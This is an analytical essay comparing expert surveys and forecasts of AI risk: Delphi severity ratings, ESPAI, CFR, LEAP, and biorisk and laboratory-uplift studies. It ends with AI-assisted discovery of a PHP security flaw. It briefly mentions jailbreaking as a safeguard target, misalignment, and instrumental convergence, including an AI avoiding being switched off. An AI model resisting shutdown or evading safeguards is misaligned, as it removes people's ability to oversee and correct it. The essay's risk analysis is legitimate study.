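The experts divided their points once for each of two scenarios. Under *business as usual*, organisations and governments add no new protections against AI risks. Under *pragmatic mitigations*, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The team kept that description short because it feared that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would influence the answers. As a result, different experts may have imagined quite different policies.

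### The five highest risks

The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the panel's average.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Experts claiming expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 68 |
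| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 84 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 71 |

The order of these five means very little. The first and the last differ by 0.05 on a five-point scale, the same as if every expert moved five of their 100 points up one level. The chances of catastrophe differ more, but most of the intervals overlap heavily. The study does show that these risks belong near the top of a list of 24, of which 18 had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe.

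Some categories also overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers what the AI can do, such as deceiving people, designing weapons or breaking into computers, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or an AI with goals of its own. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon would plausibly belong to both.

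"Competitive dynamics" refers to companies or countries racing each other and releasing unsafe systems as a result. Slattery, one of the researchers, calls it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" (quoted by Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*). Suppose a company rushes out a model in 2028 to beat a rival, regulators miss its flaws, and criminals use it to shut down a country's banks. An expert could count that disaster under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks. This overlap doesn't make any one rating wrong, but adding the ratings together would count the same disaster several times.

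Even without the overlap, the ratings don't give the chance of at least one catastrophe. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one occurring would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If every possible catastrophe were instead part of the same disaster, the overall chance would be no higher than that of the most likely risk, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined figure and warn readers not to infer one.

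### Ranking by the average or by the worst case

The study ranks risks by *mean severity*, which it calculates by multiplying each level by its probability and adding the results. If *p*₁ is the chance of negligible harm and *p*₅ the chance of catastrophe, the mean severity is

*S* = 1·*p*₁ + 2·*p*₂ + 3·*p*₃ + 4·*p*₄ + 5·*p*₅

Two risks can have nearly the same mean and still be very different. Here are two invented ones.

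| | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Mean severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 2% | 8% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 3.48 |
| Risk B | 10% | 15% | 25% | 20% | 30% | 3.45 |

The mean for risk A is 0.02 + 0.16 + 1.20 + 1.60 + 0.50 = 3.48, slightly higher than the mean for risk B, which is 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.75 + 0.80 + 1.50 = 3.45. Risk A is almost certain to do real damage. Risk B has a one in four chance of doing little or nothing, but it is three times as likely as risk A to end in catastrophe.

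The mean hides this because it treats every step on the scale as equal. In money, losses grow about a hundredfold with each step between the first four levels, and by more in the last step. If a typical severe loss is $1 billion and a typical catastrophic one is $1 trillion, the expected loss is about $100 billion for risk A and $300 billion for risk B, with more than 99% of each coming from the catastrophic level. For someone who wants to reduce expected losses, the ranking therefore depends almost entirely on each risk's chance of catastrophe.

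The choice also changes the real ranking. AI misalignment, in which a system acts against the goals of its designers or users, had roughly a 17% chance of catastrophe, higher than false information (12.8%) and about the same as competitive dynamics. But misalignment is missing from the published top five because its mean severity was lower. Its ratings evidently resembled risk B's, with more weight on both the worst outcome and the mild ones.

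Some of that spread is disagreement between experts. One panellist wrote that AI tools were not yet advanced enough to create their own goals. Another expected that by 2030 models would complete 40-to-80-hour engineering tasks without help, and thought this would make sustained attacks on critical infrastructure possible. Saeri and colleagues found that disagreement was greatest about the extremes, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment and power centralisation. An average can hide this disagreement. If 80 experts give a risk a 5% chance of catastrophe and 20 give it 90%, the average is 22%, though no expert gave an estimate close to that.

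The chance of catastrophe is more important than mean severity, but estimates of it are less reliable. A list of dangers should probably still rank by the chance of catastrophe and show the uncertainty, since a ranking by mean severity is more stable because it largely ignores the outcomes that matter most.

### How literally to take the percentages

The panellists are specialists in AI risk, and nobody has tested how accurately they forecast. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because generalist forecasters would struggle to tell 24 technical risks apart, but also cite research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. The experts also rated only their own subjects, which they may have chosen because those subjects worried them.

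The ratings may also be too low, because most experts who made forecasts in 2025 expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. A panellist who made the same mistake would have underestimated what AI could do by 2030. It isn't clear which error is larger. The first probably matters more for risks that barely depend on new abilities, such as environmental harm, and the second for cyberattacks.

Comparing the panel with forecasting tournaments doesn't settle the question. Tournament forecasters have given AI a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, but their threshold was about 800 million deaths, not one million. Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. This standard is loose because a 21.5% estimate would meet it even if the platforms put the chance at about 2%.

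The word "catastrophic" is a bigger problem because its thresholds, a $100 billion loss and a million deaths, are far from equivalent. The loss is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output, while a million deaths would be one of the worst disasters in modern history. US government agencies typically value preventing one death at $10 million or more. At $10 million each, a million deaths are equivalent to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. A $100 billion loss is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, which is only "severe" on the study's scale.

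A panellist who gave cyberattacks a 20% chance of catastrophe may therefore have been thinking mainly of expensive ones. The financial threshold was originally even lower, at $10 billion. The team raised it after six experts tested the survey, because estimates already put yearly damage above that figure. The change left a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic", and a $50 billion loss would fall into it.

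The survey also did not specify what the harm should be compared with. One panellist gave the example of a formula doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate it in certain groups, so patients in those groups miss out on transplants and some of them die. But if the alternative is an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance won't cover, it is unclear how many of those deaths the formula causes. The same question applies to almost every risk on the list, because fraud, propaganda and inequality all existed before AI. Someone who counts all AI-assisted fraud will give a much higher rating than someone who counts only the fraud that would not otherwise have happened.

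Saeri and colleagues argue that many frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as "intolerable", and cite US dam safety guidelines. But engineers can inspect a dam and study past failures. The team itself calls 10% a "descriptive reference level" and warns that small changes to the scale could move some risks across it. The ratings are good evidence that informed people see several serious dangers, but they are not accurate enough to compare with engineering limits.

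Burnham quotes Slattery making a more modest claim for the results: "these are the things that experts think are worth paying attention to now."

### What mitigations would change

The experts expected pragmatic mitigations to reduce the severity of all 24 risks, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. Five risks still had a chance of catastrophe above 10%:

- dangerous capabilities (12%)
- weapons and cyberattacks (12%)
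- environmental harm (12%)
- inequality and unemployment (11%)
- power centralisation (11%)

False information and competitive dynamics were in the earlier top five but are not on this list. The chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell to 7%, a relative drop of 58%. This was the largest relative drop among the risks for which the paper gives both figures, followed by misalignment (47%), dangerous capabilities (44%), weapons and cyberattacks (43%) and power centralisation (39%).

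Experts probably rated the race between companies and countries as so easy to fix because of the scenario they were asked to assume. If organisations and governments are all making sensible efforts to reduce the risks, they have already eased off the race to some extent.

Environmental harm is the weakest entry on the list. Only 34 experts claimed to know about it, and 12% is a very high probability for a catastrophe, which the environmental scale defines as devastation across a continent. The paper supports the figure with a comment that data centres will keep using energy and straining resources. That is a real harm, but it is far from a catastrophe by 2030. Some of the 34 may have had financial losses in mind instead.

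Saeri and colleagues did not ask how well any particular measure would work or what it would cost, so the study can't show where effort would do the most good. A risk with a 21% chance of catastrophe might be almost impossible to reduce, while one with an 8% chance might have a cheap remedy. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's online summary, goes beyond the data in two places. It attributes three policy conclusions to the experts, including the need for enforceable rules and international coordination, but these are mainly the research team's inferences. It also refers to "many risks" that stayed above 10% despite mitigations, when five of 24 did.

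The experts gave most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and rated users and the wider public as the most vulnerable. One panellist who disagreed about users compared general-purpose AI to a knife, and argued that holding manufacturers responsible for every crime would leave the world with blunt knives.

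The experts judged information, national security and finance to be the most exposed of 14 economic sectors. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which had an interest in the result for finance, funded the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues state that it had no influence on the data or the analysis.

One of the 24 risks, harm to AI systems themselves, is missing from the paper's charts. The severity scale didn't cover such harm, and the experts didn't know how to rate it, so its low score isn't evidence that they thought it unimportant.

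### What worried the panel most

The team also asked all 272 experts to choose up to three risks, from the list of 24, that concerned them most over the next five years. This time they could choose risks outside their own field.

| Risk | Share of experts choosing it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
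| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

If the experts had chosen three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. The most popular choice got only about twice that, so the experts did not agree on one main fear.

Weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and dangerous capabilities rank in the top five by both methods, which makes them the study's most dependable results. Competitive dynamics had one of the highest severity ratings but is not among them. People asked what worries them may name the disaster rather than the race that led to it. The largest disagreement the paper describes between the two methods is over relying too heavily on AI, including emotional dependence on chatbots. This was the eighth most common concern but only 20th by severity. Dependence can hurt many people without causing anything that would rate as a catastrophe on the severity scale, and experts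 may also have seen it in their own lives.

How the team divided the risks also affected the ranking. It split harmful information into three categories: false information that AI spreads by accident, deliberate disinformation and surveillance, and the loss of a shared sense of reality. Of the respondents, 22.1% chose the second category and 21.6% chose the third. Since one person could choose both, a category combining those two would have received between 22.1% and 43.7%. It would have passed weapons and cyberattacks as the most common concern if its share had been above about 27.5%.

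### How AI researchers see the risks

In the 2023 ESPAI survey, AI researchers rated how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, such as deepfakes, came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Manipulation of public opinion was second, at 79%. Seventy-three percent chose the same ratings for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Worsening economic inequality received 71%.

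These results differ from the Delphi panel's, in which false information had the lowest chance of catastrophe among the top five risks. The two are compatible because the Delphi study asked about likelihood and severity separately, while ESPAI combined them in one question. The surveys also differed in date, time span and type of expert, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from the wording.

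ESPAI also asked about human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, using three versions of the question for different respondents.

| Cause in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of advanced AI is only one of the ways it could lead to extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from advanced AI overall. Yet its median estimate was twice as high. Naming a way for the disaster to happen seems to have made it easier to imagine. In every version of the question, the mean was far above the median because a minority of researchers gave very high answers.

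The 5% figure made headlines in January 2024, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism that the survey may have been biased towards an alarmist view. AI Impacts' checks on who replied mostly count against this. A stronger objection is that few people can tell a 5% chance of extinction from a 1% or a 0.1% chance, and many may write "5%" to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". The "1 in X" wording that lowered the public's estimates so sharply might lower researchers' too. The result is good evidence that many AI researchers take the possibility of extinction seriously, but it doesn't reliably show how likely extinction is.

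Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers think of AI. *P(doom)* is slang for the probability that AI leads to a disaster such as human extinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that one group saw AI as a tool that people can control and the other saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to share some intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. This could mean that they would worry more if they knew the arguments, or that people who find the subject unconvincing don't read about it.

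A team at University College London (UCL) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries a single open question, "What worries you most about AI?", instead of asking for probabilities. An advantage of this format is that it doesn't limit answers to a list drawn up in advance. A threat to human existence was not the main answer, according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* This is consistent with ESPAI, because someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction in the distant future can easily worry more about something that is already happening.

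Researchers may have become more worried since those surveys. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Their answers are about policy and don't rank the risks, since someone might want a slowdown because of unemployment, cyberattacks or loss of control. The result also combines two very different policies, so the majority could consist almost entirely of people who want to slow development rather than stop it.

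### Foreign policy and security specialists

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, surveyed its members and those of partner institutes from April to June 2026. Brandt and Segal report 362 responses, 237 of them complete, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. Only 39% of respondents rated themselves familiar with the technical side of AI, compared with 73% for international relations. Of those who gave their details, 84% lived in North America and 41% were 65 or older.

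Brandt and Segal found that 61% of respondents aged 35 to 49 expected the ability to build frontier AI to remain concentrated in 2035, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over. Overall, 54% expected that ability to spread to dozens of states and other actors. In a younger sample, a majority might well have expected concentration, which would give a different picture of who could misuse the most advanced systems.

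In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* listed labour market disruption, democratic backsliding and regulatory capture (AI companies gaining power over the governments that should oversee them) among the respondents' top concerns. But these were three of only four specific answers offered in the questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, to a question about where the failure of institutions to keep up with AI was most likely to cause instability. The fourth answer, that courts would be unable to deal with harms from AI, ranked below the other three.

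Respondents rated how much a serious AI accident would affect their estimates if it happened. More than 70% thought it would make international rules more coherent, and a similar share thought the same of a binding treaty. These answers are not predictions of what is most likely to trigger change, although the same summary states that more than 70% of respondents consider an accident the most likely trigger.

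The survey's answers about governments are more useful. Only 5% of respondents expected domestic institutions to keep pace with AI by 2035, and more than 80% expected international governance to be fragmented. If the respondents are right, the Delphi panel's business-as-usual ratings may be a better guide than its lower ratings, which assume sensible mitigations.

At about the same time, the Institute for Security and Technology, another US think tank, surveyed people with national security experience for *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026). The survey was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Misuse by adversaries came first, with 72% of respondents ranking it among the top three threats to US national security, and automated disinformation came second. This fits the Delphi panel's concern about weapons and cyberattacks, although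 people who have spent their careers watching adversaries could be expected to name them first. The CFR respondents might have done the same, but their question about instability didn't include that option.

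## How much danger a more capable AI adds

The Delphi panel's ratings don't show how much of each danger depends on AI becoming more capable. Researchers estimate this with *conditional forecasts*, which are probabilities that assume another event happens. Forecasters estimate the chance of a harm if a capability arrives and the chance if it doesn't, and the researchers compare the two.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives an example from politics: if the Democrats win the next election, how does that affect the chance of a stock market crash? For a harm *H* and a capability *C*, the answers should fit together like this, where the vertical bar means "if":

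P(*H*) = P(*C*) · P(*H* | *C*) + [1 − P(*C*)] · P(*H* | not *C*)

Suppose someone estimates a 10% chance of disaster with the capability, a 2% chance without it, and a 50% chance that it arrives. The overall chance of disaster is then 6%. If new evidence makes the capability 80% likely, researchers can update the overall chance to 8.4% without repeating the survey.

### Why the difference is not a pure effect

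In this example, risk is eight percentage points higher in futures with the capability than in futures without it. The capability may not account for the whole difference, because these futures may also differ in other ways, some of which could be dangerous in themselves.

Disaster can be more likely in futures with rapid AI progress even if the progress itself does no harm. In a hypothetical example, there is a 50% chance of a hostile race between two countries. The chance of disaster is 10% with a race and 2% without one, however capable AI becomes. The race also speeds up research, so progress is rapid in 75% of futures with a race and 25% of those without. A forecaster who knows all this should put the chance of disaster at 8% if progress is rapid and 4% if it is slow. The difference comes entirely from the race, so slowing research without ending the race would not reduce the danger.

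The bias can also work in the opposite direction, making rapid progress look safer than it is. A catastrophe in 2028 would probably halt AI research, so if progress stays rapid until 2030, there was probably no early catastrophe.

Conditional forecasts are also hard to check, because if progress turns out to be rapid, nobody will learn what would have happened had it been slow. Alexander lists conditional forecasting among the skills that AI forecasters have yet to prove, but the Forecasting Research Institute is already collecting such forecasts from them. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a dashboard that AI models update every week, includes estimates of how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected.

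### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the largest set of human answers, collected in the ninth wave of LEAP from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panellists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population (over 800 million people today) within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

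| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.92 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 4 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 8 |

These are the median expert's answers. The institute describes the increase as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100. Under rapid progress, the risk by 2030 is more than 12 times as high, but still only 1%.

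The scenarios describe AI only up to the end of 2030. A panellist who assumed slow progress until then could still expect AI to overtake people in 2040, and some of the 2% risk by 2100 presumably comes from futures like that. The table therefore mainly compares very capable AI soon with very capable AI later. The difference in risk between having such AI and never having it could be larger.

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid AI progress is dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and lead governments to impose protections.

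The panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released both models. It shows that a government can act quickly, though restricting foreigners' access does little to prevent misuse or accidents at home.

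The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts put the risk of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 when they assume no particular pace of AI progress. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the conditional estimates would produce both figures if rapid progress had about a one in four chance. Rapid progress would then account for about 80% of the risk by 2030. If slow and rapid progress were equally likely, the risk would be 0.54% by 2030 and 3% by 2050. These calculations are rough because LEAP also has a moderate scenario and medians don't have to add up in this way.

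### AI's share of all catastrophic risk

Panellists also estimated the chance of an equally deadly catastrophe from any cause. The median expert put this at 15% by 2100 if progress is rapid, compared with 10% for AI-related catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated AI's share of the total for each respondent. The median share was about two thirds under rapid progress and 30% under slow progress.

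Panellists who assigned AI a large share of the risk argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one happening without AI. Those who assigned it a small share rejected this argument and saw the other main dangers as substantial in their own right.

Part of this disagreement is about what to count. Suppose a government starts a nuclear war after a faulty warning from an AI system. The war is certainly "AI-related", but the institute's report also describes the catastrophe it considers as "directly caused by AI", which is a stricter test. If armies and laboratories everywhere use AI, the share of risk that is "AI-related" will approach 100% even if the world becomes no more dangerous.

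The totals are more informative than the shares, because they show that the risk from causes other than AI is about 5% whether progress is rapid or slow. Under rapid progress, it is about 15% − 10% = 5%. Under slow progress, AI's 2% risk is 30% of the total, so the total is nearly 7% and other causes again account for about 5%. On this rough calculation, the typical expert expected rapid progress to add danger from AI without much changing the danger from other causes. That is a little surprising, because AI could plausibly change those other dangers, for example by helping to stop or start pandemics.

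LEAP also asked about a political harm, the spread of authoritarian rule among the world's ten largest economies. Two of them, China and Russia, are authoritarian according to the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. The median expert expected that number to stay about the same until 2040, but gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian under rapid AI progress. The report gives no matching figure for slow progress, so it doesn't show how much of this risk comes with faster AI.

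The tenth wave, in June and July, applied the same scenarios to benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the median expert's forecast that tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria would together kill 1.65 million people in 2050 under slow progress and 500,000 under rapid progress, a difference of 1.15 million. An extra eight percentage points of risk of at least 800 million deaths is equivalent to at least 64 million expected deaths. Saving that many people from the three diseases would take more than fifty years at 1.15 million a year. But those diseases are only a small part of the possible benefit. Experts also expected US life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years under rapid progress, ten years more than under slow progress. Neither survey included a question about whether the benefits would be worth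 the danger.

### Language models and epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, linked risk to particular capabilities of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, rather than to "rapid progress", which covers almost everything AI might do. It summarises forecasts from 22 top generalist forecasters and 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, 27 of whom knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

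The respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%. The respondents then considered 13 possible capabilities, each time assuming that tests in early 2026 had shown that AI had it. When they assumed that AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%. Several other capabilities led to similar increases, and the generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

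The experts thought that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. In another scenario, AI enabled half of non-experts to produce influenza virus, and the median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if governments and companies took these measures:

- AI companies keep their most capable models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private, so that nobody else can run or alter the models.
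- They also protect the models against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules.
- Major economies require companies that make genetic material to check their customers and orders.

Together, these measures would remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI added (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). A country that adopted only one of them couldn't expect the same result. Keeping model weights private may be the hardest measure, because a company can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

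### The capability came early

Most respondents thought that AI would not match the best virology team until after 2030. By April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, models had begun to surpass individual experts a year earlier. The respondents therefore seem to have misjudged existing models as well as future ones.

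Taken literally, the study's answer for 2028 should now be 1.5%. But when the institute later surveyed another group, the median was 0.3% again. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage, so any effect of the change should have been to raise the answer.

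The two groups may have disagreed, or some of the second group may not have known about the test result. It seems more likely that passing the test implied less about an AI's other abilities than people had expected. Someone who expected AI to pass the test in 2032 probably pictured an AI that was also much better at everything else, but the AI that passed it in 2025 lacked that broad ability.

Causing an epidemic also takes more ability than passing the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an AI model tested on the text-only questions, points out that the test measures knowledge and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. It reports that human experts scored 21.1% on those questions. An AI could therefore match experts and still get most of the questions wrong.

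### A test in the laboratory

A better test is whether AI helps people do the practical work. In 2025, Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran an eight-week randomised trial with 153 novices. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use several language models, some with their biological safeguards removed. The main measure was how many people completed three basic laboratory tasks.

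| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial detected no benefit from the models. The percentages correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a small benefit. A rough calculation suggests that a true benefit of more than about six percentage points is unlikely, compared with a gap of 15 points between the two median forecasts.

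Parry and colleagues then told the forecasters the result and asked again about an outbreak in 2028. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This is a small change for such a surprising result, but most people expect models to improve, and a trial of 2025 models is weak evidence about 2028.

The forecasters also considered a repeat of the trial with newer models. Their median risk estimate was 0.7% if 25% of the people with models succeeded and only 5% of those without, and 1.3% if half of the novices succeeded. The 2025 experts had estimated nearly the same risk, 1.5%, for an AI that did well on a written test. They appear to have given the written test too much weight, and a practical trial would probably be a better milestone for a list of dangerous capabilities.

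Most forecasters expected only slow improvement in such a trial, with 7% of the people with access to models succeeding in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These forecasts deserve little confidence because experts greatly underestimated how well models would do on the written test, then overestimated how much they would help in the laboratory.

### Comparing the studies

In its ninth wave, LEAP also asked about disasters much smaller than one that kills a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Panellists most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

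Experts estimated that if such an event ever happens, there is a 25% chance it will happen by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these by the 62% chance that it happens at all gives an overall chance of about 15.5% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. For superforecasters, the figures are 17.5% and 35%.

The Delphi panel put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by 2030 at 21.5%. This was higher than the other panel's estimate, even though the Delphi panel's threshold was a million deaths instead of 50. Any event that kills a million people also kills 50, so nobody could consistently think the larger disaster more likely. The panels consisted of different people, but the discrepancy still needs explaining.

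| Harm | Period | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | To 2031 | None | About 15% (calculated from LEAP medians) |
| Catastrophe from dangerous capabilities: over a million deaths, $100 billion lost, or comparable social harm | To 2030 | No new protections | 21.5% (Delphi mean) |
| The same | To 2030 | Sensible protections | 12% (Delphi mean) |
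| Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 2028 only | None | 0.3% (median of biology and biosecurity experts) |
| AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity | To 2030 | None | 0.3% (LEAP median) |

The dates don't explain why the Delphi figure is higher than LEAP's. The Delphi experts answered at least six months before LEAP's panel, when AI was less capable, and their forecast period ended no later than the panel's. Both differences should have made the Delphi figure lower.

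The two questions use the same financial threshold, so they are more similar than their death tolls suggest. If most Delphi experts were thinking of a $100 billion loss, they were forecasting something very similar to LEAP's event. That could make the two answers roughly equal, but it couldn't make the Delphi figure higher.

Different definitions of harm could explain the gap between the LEAP and Delphi estimates. LEAP required the harm to come from an event, while MIT FutureTech's Delphi study asked how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" a risk over five years. An expert could reasonably answer the Delphi question by adding up thousands of small losses. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, from all causes, already total about $21 billion a year, or more than $100 billion over five years. The Delphi scale also included harm to democracy, privacy and human rights, which need not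 involve deaths or financial loss.

The two groups also worked from different assumptions about protections. The Delphi experts' 21.5% is for a future in which nobody adds any, while LEAP's panellists could assume whatever protections they expected. When the Delphi experts assumed sensible protections, their figure fell to 12%, below LEAP's 15%.

The two studies also differ in that Saeri and colleagues report the mean answer and LEAP reports the median. In the 2023 ESPAI survey, the mean estimate of extinction risk was more than three times the median (16.2% against 5%). If the Delphi answers were equally skewed, their median would be about 7%.

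The format may also have raised the Delphi figure. Someone with no idea what to expect might split the 100 points evenly among the five severity levels, which would give a 20% chance of catastrophe. The experts clearly didn't just do this, since their answers differed between risks, but they may still have put some points on the catastrophe level because it was listed. LEAP's question didn't have a list of severity levels to fill in.

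Another possible explanation is that the Delphi experts rated only their own fields and may have been unusually worried about them. This probably contributed, but LEAP's results give little support for it. LEAP's superforecasters, who are mostly not AI specialists, thought a major harm event was more likely than its experts did.

The Delphi study's use of a mean and its assumption about protections are probably the most important explanations, because either one alone could reverse the order of the two figures. Researchers could test the first by publishing the Delphi median and the second by asking LEAP's panel to make the same assumption about protections.

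The other studies also suggest that the 21.5% is mostly about harms other than mass death, so "a one in five chance that AI kills a million people by 2030" is a poor summary of the Delphi result. The LEAP experts' forecasts imply that the chance of an AI disaster with a million deaths by 2030 is between 0.3%, their figure for the death of a tenth of humanity, and about 15%. If the chance falls steadily as the death toll rises, with both on logarithmic scales, it would be about 1.5%. The epidemic study gives a similar result, since its yearly risk of 0.3% comes to about 1.5% over five years. Even its 1.5% yearly risk with a more capable AI comes to only about 7%. Those figures are for epidemics alone, but they include epidemics with a tenth as many deaths as the Delphi panel's threshold.

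## Cyberattacks and failures in critical systems

LEAP's panellists most often expected a major AI-driven harm event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. The low threshold for such an event, 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, probably affected this order, because a single accident such as a train crash can kill 50 people. Weapons might well have ranked higher if the threshold had been a million deaths.

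AI can contribute to these disasters in three ways. People can use it to attack computers, outsiders can attack an AI system, and an AI can make mistakes in a system that society depends on. These require different capabilities and become dangerous at different times.

| Route | What it takes | Date that matters | Fair human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| People attack with AI | AI that finds flaws in software and turns them into working attacks | Feasibility | Professional penetration testers |
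| People attack an AI system | AI that has valuable access and that outsiders can deceive or tamper with | Adoption | An employee with the same access |
| AI makes errors in a critical system | AI that an organisation trusts with important work and that sometimes fails | Adoption | The operator or software it replaces |

Cyberattacks that use AI become a danger as soon as they are feasible, but an unreliable AI for running power grids can cause a failure only after a grid company installs it. Because the danger of such failures depends partly on what the AI controls, a mediocre model that controls a hospital's drug orders may be more dangerous than an excellent model that doesn't control any system.

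### What AI can do for an attacker

AI beat forecasters' expectations on the Cybench contests in 2025, but contest tasks have a known solution and no one defending the target. METR's time horizons combine cybersecurity with other software work, so they don't give a separate figure for hacking.

Real software provides a better test. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes how people found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. The security firm Quarkslab audited the language in 2024. While fixing one of the problems it reported, a PHP developer noticed the first signs of a fault in how PHP handles running out of memory. The developers suspected that an attacker could exploit the fault, but nobody found a way.

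Another firm, Calif, began an AI-assisted audit on 30 July 2026. Twelve days later, one of its researchers reported a way to run code on a PHP server without logging in. OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day.

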